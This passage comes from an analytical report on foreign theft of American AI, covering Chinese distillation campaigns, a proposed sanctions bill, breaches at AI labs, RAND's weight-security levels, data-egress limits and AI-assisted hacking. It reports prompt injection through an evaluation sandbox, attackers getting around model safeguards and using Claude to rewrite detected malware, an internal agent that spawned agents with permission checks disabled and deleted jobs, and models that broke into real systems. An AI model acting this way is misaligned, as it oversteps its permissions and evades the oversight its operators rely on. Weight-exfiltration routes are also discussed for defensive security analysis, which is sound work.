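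Chinese officials almost certainly had some awareness of the later campaigns, because the United States complained to them directly. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on April 24, 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It also sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two days before the message to Beijing and continued for six weeks after it. The cable didn't name Alibaba, but Chinese officials knew by then that Washington considered the practice theft, and there is no sign that they tried to stop it.

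The later campaigns therefore probably belong in the tolerated grade. For those of 2024 and 2025, the only public basis for saying Beijing knew is the agencies' claim that it did. Toleration also means less here than it would for hacking, because governments don't usually make their companies obey foreign websites' terms of use. Nobody has published an order, a payment, or a message in which an official discussed distillation with any of the six companies. The companies had plenty of reason to copy American models without being told to, since they were competing with each other and short of chips.

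Beijing rejected the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Neither spokesperson's statement addressed the account numbers or the technical evidence.

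### Theft or a breach of terms

US officials and CNAS regard the campaigns as a national security threat that US companies cannot deal with alone. Just Security argues that bans and filters will not deter distillers, who gain a great deal and lose only some accounts. It recommends that the government start with export restrictions on the distilling companies and, if they continue, impose sanctions that freeze their property.

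The opposing view is that distillation is common in the industry and that the Chinese companies mainly broke a contract. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as being about where theft ends and standard practice begins. OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models with permission. Critics also point out, as Johnson reported, that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying. Several lawsuits over this are ongoing.

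The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't excuse the false accounts. A company that trains a model on answers it bought under its own name may be breaking a contract, but one that uses thousands of false identities to get answers it knows the seller would refuse it is deceiving the seller. CNAS thinks this may be wire fraud and unauthorised computer access under US law.

The answers are harder to call stolen trade secrets, since the owner supplies them to any paying customer. Just Security calls this a novel legal question. The prosecution's best argument would probably concern the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many American developers hide. But Anthropic described one technique in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Claude's reply would have been a reconstruction, which could differ from the hidden text but still be useful for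 training.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and that it greatly reduces their time and costs. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

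CNAS similarly argues that the companies, which are skilled, well funded and in fierce competition, would be unlikely to put so much effort into something that did not work. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that distillation improved publicly available models on particular tests, and a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who has urged Chinese companies to break free from their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead.

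This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps a good deal, but it doesn't show that the companies depend on it. A company may ask Claude millions of questions because the answers are cheaper than the alternatives, and it might do nearly as well by paying experts or using its own model. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

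Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. Copying of programming skills could explain this, but so could developers' concentrating on skills that customers pay for. Just Security supports sanctions but says the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one company's work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Claude's answers could have improved such a model, but Moonshot still had to design it, find the chips and pre-train it. Kratsios seems to accept this, because in the same statement he accused Moonshot of training its models on advanced American servers. Moonshot says K3 is weaker overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

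Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". He was probably too confident. A model trained only on another model's answers usually falls short of the original, but a company can combine distilled data with its own research. A copy that stays slightly behind can also seriously harm American companies if it is much cheaper.

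An analyst named Qian told ASIS, an association of security professionals, that beliefs about the sources of China's AI progress are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### The proposed act

Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Putting a company on the Entity List, which badly damaged the chipmaker Jinhua, might not stop it from querying American models. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat API access to a model as subject to export controls. The law behind the sanctions on Ding's start-up covers only trade secrets, so to use it against distillation, officials would first have to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets.

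The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Republican members introduced on April 15, would create a process specifically for responding to distillation. As introduced, it would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" and who sold them access. The State Department would publish the attackers' names. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property.

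The bill would also require the government to identify any Chinese, Russian or other listed government agencies that had given the attackers "material assistance". That could improve the public evidence of state involvement, though the details could go in a classified annex to the report to Congress.

The bill defines an attack broadly. Unauthorised extraction counts if it bypasses access controls, uses false credentials or violates terms that forbid training another model on the answers, so a company could qualify without deceiving anyone. Under the text as introduced, a German start-up that broke a chatbot's terms by training a small model on its answers could end up on the same public list as DeepSeek. The bill covers only foreign entities, so an American start-up could not be listed for doing the same.

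*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the objections to this. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, which makes them a poor basis for federal sanctions. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also worry that the public list would rely too heavily on accusations by AI companies, and want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. These changes seem sensible, and the campaigns Anthropic described would still fall under the narrower definition.

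The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on April 22. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists votes in the full House and the Senate as pending. Chan suggested in April that President Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing. Just Security wrote that Congress might add the act to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October, and that a Senate committee had approved another.

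The act had still not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that members of both parties had proposed a milder bill in October. The bill would have a federal standards agency advise American companies on how to defend themselves.

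## Breaches at AI companies and how well model weights are guarded

As of December 5, 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The weights of two strong models leaked online in 2023 and 2024, but nobody has tied either leak to a government. In other incidents, outsiders obtained research discussions or documents, or used a model without authorisation. A capable state could probably get more. Security reviewers reportedly rate the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic as too weak to keep such a state out, and Anthropic has admitted that its own are.

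### What outsiders have obtained so far

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024, citing people familiar with it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, so no weights left the company. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It published no evidence for this belief, and a freelancer working for an intelligence service might have looked like a private individual too.

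In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Meta had released the model about a week earlier, offering the weights only to researchers who applied. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and said the copy was a compressed version of an old model. RAND cites both cases to support its statement that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had been "irreversibly leaked".

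In both cases the weights got out through people who had received them from the company, so neither leak tests the defences around weights that a company keeps to itself. There is no sign that a state caused either leak, though any state could have downloaded the models along with everyone else.

The known incidents of 2026 did not involve weights. Documents that leaked from Anthropic in March described Mythos, a model it had not yet released, and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks, according to *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026). In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within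 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), which summarises a risk report Anthropic published in August.

That risk report also revealed a weakness that a government could have exploited. Outside vendors hired and vetted about 50,000 people to rate or test Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got hired at one of these vendors. Such a person could have questioned the models without the usual filters against biological weapons, but would still have been far from getting access to the weights.

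A Russian-speaking criminal group tried to reach a pre-release version of Claude, according to *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). The group first obtained API keys for several model providers by hiding malicious instructions in a sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. It then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days in search of the model. Anthropic said every attempt failed. It described the group as financially motivated and did not link it to a government.

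Spies may also be interested in what AI researchers say to each other. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a hidden microphone in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. Such a device could record someone explaining a training method.

The absence of a confirmed state theft is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most such intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a theft from 2025 could easily still be unknown. A policy proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a federal agency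 within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under such a rule, a lack of reports would be somewhat better evidence that no theft had occurred, although companies can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study, the usual standard for judging these defences, lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many are common in breaches of all kinds, such as exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords, bribing staff and compromising suppliers. Less common methods include a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from the signals that equipment gives off while it runs. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

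RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them. The first class covers amateurs, the second covers professional hackers making a moderate effort, and the third covers crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, which the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations to which those countries give top priority. The same government hackers can therefore fall into either of the top two classes, depending on the priority of the target.

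Experts helped RAND score each combination of attacker class and attack route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Eight routes got the lowest score for all three weaker classes but a higher score for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered those eight routes.

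Each of RAND's security levels matches one class of attacker.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A second proof of identity at login; logs of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security staff always available; tests by outside hackers |
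| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no unauthorised devices; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; extremely reliable suppliers, or none |

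At SL3, a researcher can still experiment with a model, but only through a simple program that passes requests to it and returns the results. An intruder who takes over the researcher's laptop gets the same restricted access. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight, because a state may know of enough undisclosed software flaws to get through several.

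The main technical change at SL4 is confidential computing. A server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and someone who controls the server could copy them then. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Many of the experts independently recommended this as the next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider the technology ready for everyday use with large models.

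RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Even a company at SL4 would be vulnerable to a state that made stealing the weights one of its top priorities, so the level a company needs depends heavily on how much a foreign government wants its model.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A rating on this scale is therefore an informed judgement about a company's defences, and two good reviewers could differ by a level. It is also of little use for a company with one bad gap, since an extra copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server would undo the protection everywhere else.

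### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below the level they would need against China. Reuters could not verify the report.

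Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact rating, because a reviewer without that access may miss a company's secret defences or, equally, its weaknesses. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. OpenAI had told the *Financial Times* the month before that it treated the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", but this does not indicate its security level.

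Anthropic's own documents support the general finding. Anthropic says in its August risk report that its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of zero-day attacks. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. This is better evidence than the anonymous rating because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public.

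The gap is partly by design. Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at "sophisticated non-state actors". An earlier version of the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques but excluded insiders recruited by a state, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It would not have covered someone in Ahmad Abouammo's position at Twitter. RAND's SL3 is meant to cope with insiders, so a company that fully met Anthropic's standard could still fall a little short of SL3.

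The LessWrong post argues that Anthropic had not met even its narrower promise. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, so its weights can be no safer than those computers. The policy said Anthropic should withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that it probably could not withstand such a team at one of its own providers. But a cloud company would risk its business by stealing from a large customer. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit one of the provider's employees, or to exploit the kind of supplier failure that exposed Microsoft's customers.

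Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February with a third version, which it describes as a voluntary framework. It includes measures that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It also requires the company to publish plans for improving security, but the goals in those plans are "not hard commitments". The policy does not oblige Anthropic to be able to stop a determined state by any particular date, though the company has promised to grade its own progress in public.

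According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It thinks AI models are improving faster than the defences around them. And as it gets better at stopping distillation and checking who its customers are, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its restrictions.

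The information a thief could steal from these companies has meanwhile become more valuable. Faisal writes that on December 2, two days before the *Financial Times* report, the NSA warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, goes further and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Such a discovery might fit in a short document, so defences that rely on the large size of model weights would do little to protect it.

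### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are so large, a company has an unusual defence available: it can limit how much data leaves the computing environments that hold them. Anthropic does this and calls its limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Anyone who tries to send out the whole file should either hit the limit or take so long that someone notices.

Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the data centre running it sends customers 100 billion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token, those answers come to 400 gigabytes a day, so any limit on outgoing data has to be at least that high for the service to work. A thief who used the entire allowance would need five days to copy the weights, and customers would get no answers during that time. Staying within 1 percent of the traffic to avoid attention would take 500 days, or 125 if the thief first compressed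 the weights to a quarter of their size, which would make the model somewhat worse.

The limit gives a company time to notice a theft only if the company is watching its traffic. It applies only to the connection on which the company imposes it, so it would not stop an insider with a portable drive, like Peter Williams. A company that runs its model in several data centres also has to move the full file between them occasionally, and an intruder might disguise a theft as one of those transfers. An intruder with enough control over the network could raise a limit set in software, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.

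The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave a system. Some considered such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. How disruptive a limit is probably depends on the system. A tight limit should do little harm at a data centre that only answers customers' questions, because the text it sends out takes up little data. The same limit would be much more annoying for researchers who regularly move large files.

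The August risk report lists nine other controls, according to ai.rud.is. They include two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The hourly logins would have been useful against intruders like those at Microsoft, who relied on stolen credentials that kept working. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which. It has a good reason to hide weak points from attackers, but outsiders can't tell from the list how well the controls work.

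### Recruits from the CIA and FBI

AI companies have also hired people who used to work against foreign spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Constantin summarises. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated the meeting rooms open to visitors from the rest. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

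Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. Before its November stock market listing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they were hired.

These measures address the methods that worked for Saudi Arabia at Twitter. An experienced counterintelligence officer might have asked why an employee was travelling to London to meet a prince's adviser, or how he got a $42,000 watch. But the published details cover only hires and office layouts, not whether either company has caught a spy or how many people can still access the weights.

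Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND proposed giving most staff the restricted access described for SL3, which would let them work with a model without being able to copy it.

### Hacking by AI

RAND's five classes reflect the number of people an attacker has, their skill and the attacker's budget. AI models have started to replace some of those people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the main danger is that they can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

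In one case that Riley recounts from that report, associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single token stolen from a developer to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Twitter and Google each took months to notice what an employee was doing, but with attacks this fast, even a defender who reviews the logs the next morning could be too late.

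The attackers in these break-ins used stolen credentials and unpatched equipment rather than new techniques, and a company at SL2 should mostly have those weaknesses under control. But a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates also used AI agents to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. RAND had treated the ability to find such flaws in large numbers as a mark of the strongest attackers. Some of the group's findings may have been false alarms. But if students can find a few real zero-days, a company that could withstand criminals in 2024 may not be able to in 2026.

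States use the same tools. Anthropic linked one set of accounts to a group consistent with public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence hackers who had read Microsoft executives' email. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, the group had Claude rewrite it and then used it again. Anthropic can describe only the attackers it caught using its own models, and more careful attackers may have used models that nobody monitors.

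The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published the clearest measurement of what AI can now do alone. On December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended test network until April.

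The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, which matters most for theft of weights because much of the protection at SL3 and above consists of people and software that look for unusual behaviour. The models also did not have to smuggle out terabytes of data. The test shows that breaking through a well-configured network no longer needs a team of experts, but it doesn't show that a model could steal weights from OpenAI for $168.

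A state would still have to get hold of such a model without its safeguards. It could try to get around the safeguards, as the attackers in Anthropic's report often managed to, or use a model whose weights anyone can download. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but the site presents this as an opinion and cites no test. A state could also steal the weights of the best model and train away its refusals. The first successful theft might make later ones easier.

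Defenders have the same models as attackers, usually earlier and without restrictions. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses Mythos to secure important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. Finding a flaw helps only after someone fixes it and users install the fix, while an attacker needs just one unpatched flaw. The advantage could still shift towards defenders over a few years, as easily found flaws become scarcer.

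### AI agents on the inside

AI companies now let agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, work on internal systems. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so Anthropic found out only because of the damage.

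Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident, but it has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The company still does not monitor every employee's use of AI on sensitive clusters. If an agent had copied something instead of deleting it, people would have had much less reason to investigate.

A foreign government could try to take control of such an agent by placing instructions where it will read them, such as in a web page or shared code. The Russian-speaking criminals who obtained API keys from an AI vendor's sandbox used much the same technique. RAND included it in its list in 2024, when the experts were unsure how well any AI-specific attacks would work.

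Agents have also broken into outside systems when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*. That month Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models access to the internet. No state is known to have been involved in any of these incidents, but a network that a company's own model can leave by accident is unlikely to stop someone who is trying to break in.

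### A delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes (2026).

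The delay gives Anthropic time to improve its defences somewhat before there is a stronger model to steal, but it does not protect the models the company already has. Six weeks is also short, since some of the changes RAND describes for its top security level could take years. Amodei gave alignment as the other reason for the delay, so it is unclear how much of the time will go to security.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since smaller-scale research continues. If they are right, Anthropic gave up little progress and could probably wait longer without losing much.

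### The cost of doing better

Much stronger security would change daily work at AI companies and could slow development. Mehta reports that Rosen said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Researchers at these companies constantly test ideas on large models, and extra approvals or the lack of an internet connection would delay them. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault in a product.

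Protecting training methods as well would be a greater burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that keeping these methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers have offers from several companies and might prefer one without such rules, so a company that adopted them on its own could lose some of the people whose knowledge it wanted to protect.

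Running a finished model securely may be the easier part. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that would run models but never train them. It would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most sensitive components behave as intended. RAND says one could be built today with proven technology. That is more optimistic than its 2024 assessment of SL5, but the design has a much narrower purpose. The centre would have fixed software and few outside connections, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials. It would not suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and frequent updates.

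Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. The case for a requirement is strong because AI developers, like Microsoft, have too little reason to prevent losses they don't bear. If a foreign government used a stolen model to attack power grids or hospitals, most of the damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. A rule for all American developers would also keep careful ones from falling behind their domestic rivals, a risk that is presumably part of why Anthropic refuses to commit to some measures alone. Anthropic's June proposal asks for security requirements in law, according to The Decoder.

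Such a rule would not bind developers in China. A lead over them is worth much less if they can copy the model, which weakens any argument from companies that the rule would end the US lead. A better objection is that nobody yet knows which measures would stop a state. RAND's experts disagreed most about the expensive ones, so a law that required a long list of measures could waste a great deal of effort.

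Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified assessments of the threat and access to its specialists. Companies cannot buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of which foreign unit is targeting them or which job applicant has a handler abroad. The case for the government paying for their ordinary security is poor. Anthropic, for example, sold about $81 billion of shares in its November listing, according to the Associated Press, and can pay for its own.

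The security level a law required would matter more than who paid for it. A minimum of SL3 would require little of OpenAI and Anthropic beyond what they reportedly almost have, and would leave them vulnerable to the states that worry Rosen and Neuberger. A minimum of SL4 would force them to rebuild parts of their data centres around hardware that can enforce the limits, and to accept slower research during the rebuild.

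## What the cases share and what carries over to model weights

Microsoft has two rows in this table of the seven cases because Chinese and Russian hackers broke in separately.

| Case | State link | Route | Target | Time to detection | Who noticed | Legal outcome | Gain to the taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Chinese involvement likely, grade unclear | Network intrusion | Source code, activists' email | Probably weeks | Google | No known charges | Code, perhaps a list of watched agents |
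| Microsoft, 2023 (China) | Probably directed or paid for | Network intrusion with a stolen key | Officials' email | A month for the email, perhaps two years for the key | The State Department, a customer | No known charges | Email about US–China relations |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 (Russia) | Directed | Network intrusion | Executives' email, then source code | Six or seven weeks | Microsoft | No known charges | What Microsoft knew about the hackers, customers' passwords |
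| Twitter, 2014–2015 | Directed and paid for by Saudi Arabia | Two insiders | Critics' personal details | About seven months for the engineer | Twitter, after a warning | One insider convicted, the other in Saudi Arabia | Details that could identify critics |
| Micron, 2015–2016 | Merely of benefit to China | Insiders who moved to a supplier | Chip-making documents | Sixteen months until the police searches | The supplier's IT staff | Supplier pleaded guilty, state-owned customer acquitted | Little that anyone can show |
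| Hacking tools, 2022–2025 | Merely of benefit to Russia, payment quite likely | Insider, through a broker | Eight hacking tools | Two and a half years | The FBI | Seller imprisoned, broker sanctioned | Working tools |
| Google's AI files, 2022–2023 | At most of benefit to China | Insider | Plans for AI supercomputers | Nineteen months | Google | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage, both under appeal | An investor for a start-up |
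| Distillation, 2024–2026 | Later campaigns probably tolerated by China | Customers with false accounts | Models' answers | Weeks in some campaigns, unknown in others | The AI companies | No known charges | Training data of disputed value |

### Who noticed, and how soon

Most of the intrusions were discovered within weeks, while the insiders went undetected for months or years. Insiders are harder to spot because opening a confidential file looks like ordinary work, whereas an intruder usually has to do something unusual to get in.

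But the table has only eight rows, and it can't include intrusions that nobody has found. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking group that operated from May 2018 to June 2026 for a Chinese contractor, whose clients included China's security ministry and its army. The operation outlasted several generations of AI models, although it may not have escaped any single victim's notice for all eight years.

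In half of the cases in the table, someone other than the victim gave the first warning. In two of those, the Micron and hacking-tool cases, the thief had used or sold the stolen material where an outsider could see it. A government that ran a stolen model only on its own servers would give outsiders much less to see.

### What the thieves wanted

The evidence of a state link is strongest where the thieves wanted information about people or governments. For the chip designs and the AI files, the only link anyone has shown is that China stood to benefit. This may be because governments use their own spies for intelligence and leave companies to find their own technology. Or governments may be involved in both kinds of theft but leave less evidence when they buy technology through a company.

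An intelligence service could want a strong model's weights to find software flaws, and a company could want them to build products.

Mahmood (2026) says in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from an advocacy group, that Americans should view China's distillation, thefts and sabotage as "a coordinated campaign". The table gives this little support. Five of its rows involve China, but the known links to the Chinese government range from probable direction to almost nothing. Companies that face the same chip shortage and are rewarded by their government for catching up could produce the same pattern without coordination.

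In these cases, courts have convicted people they could reach, but no government body. None of the convictions that still stand is for economic espionage. Prosecution may deter an employee who wants to stay in the United States, but it probably does little to deter a foreign government that wants the technology.

It is unclear whether distillation even belongs in a table of thefts. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that calling it "theft" is effective rhetoric but inaccurate.

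The thieves gained most from things they could use immediately, such as emails, phone numbers and working exploits, and model weights are more like these than like a chip design. But the table leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often an attempt to steal weights would succeed.

### Copying two terabytes

Model weights are much larger than most of what the thieves took in these cases. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 4.4 hours.

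| Model | Size of file | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 5.6 terabytes | 12.4 hours | 52 days |

The first row assumes that the thief compresses the weights before sending them, which makes the model somewhat worse. The last row assumes a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3, by far the largest model whose weights anyone can download, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but Toner estimated several terabytes for a leading model in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) and called stealing it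 "non-trivial but possible". Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Even the slow connection would have been fast enough in most of the cases. The transfer would take eighteen and a half days. Chinese hackers read the State Department's email for a month, and all of the insiders had far longer. Hackers have also taken this much data before. Toner told the senators that in April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

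Most of the victims in the table, however, weren't watching for terabytes of data leaving their networks. Anthropic limits outgoing data. It wrote in 2025 that it expected these limits to become strict enough that even a thief who controlled much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights out before someone noticed.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compression, points out that text compresses far better than weights do, so a company could compress its answers to customers and then lower its limit on outgoing data. If compression cut a data centre's daily answers from 400 gigabytes to 40 and the company lowered the limit to match, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 50 days rather than five to copy two terabytes of weights.

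The paper also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model would handle the customer's requests and query the stronger one, which could return only a few bits at a time. This would make copying very slow, but for tasks such as writing a long program, it would probably also waste much of the stronger model's ability.

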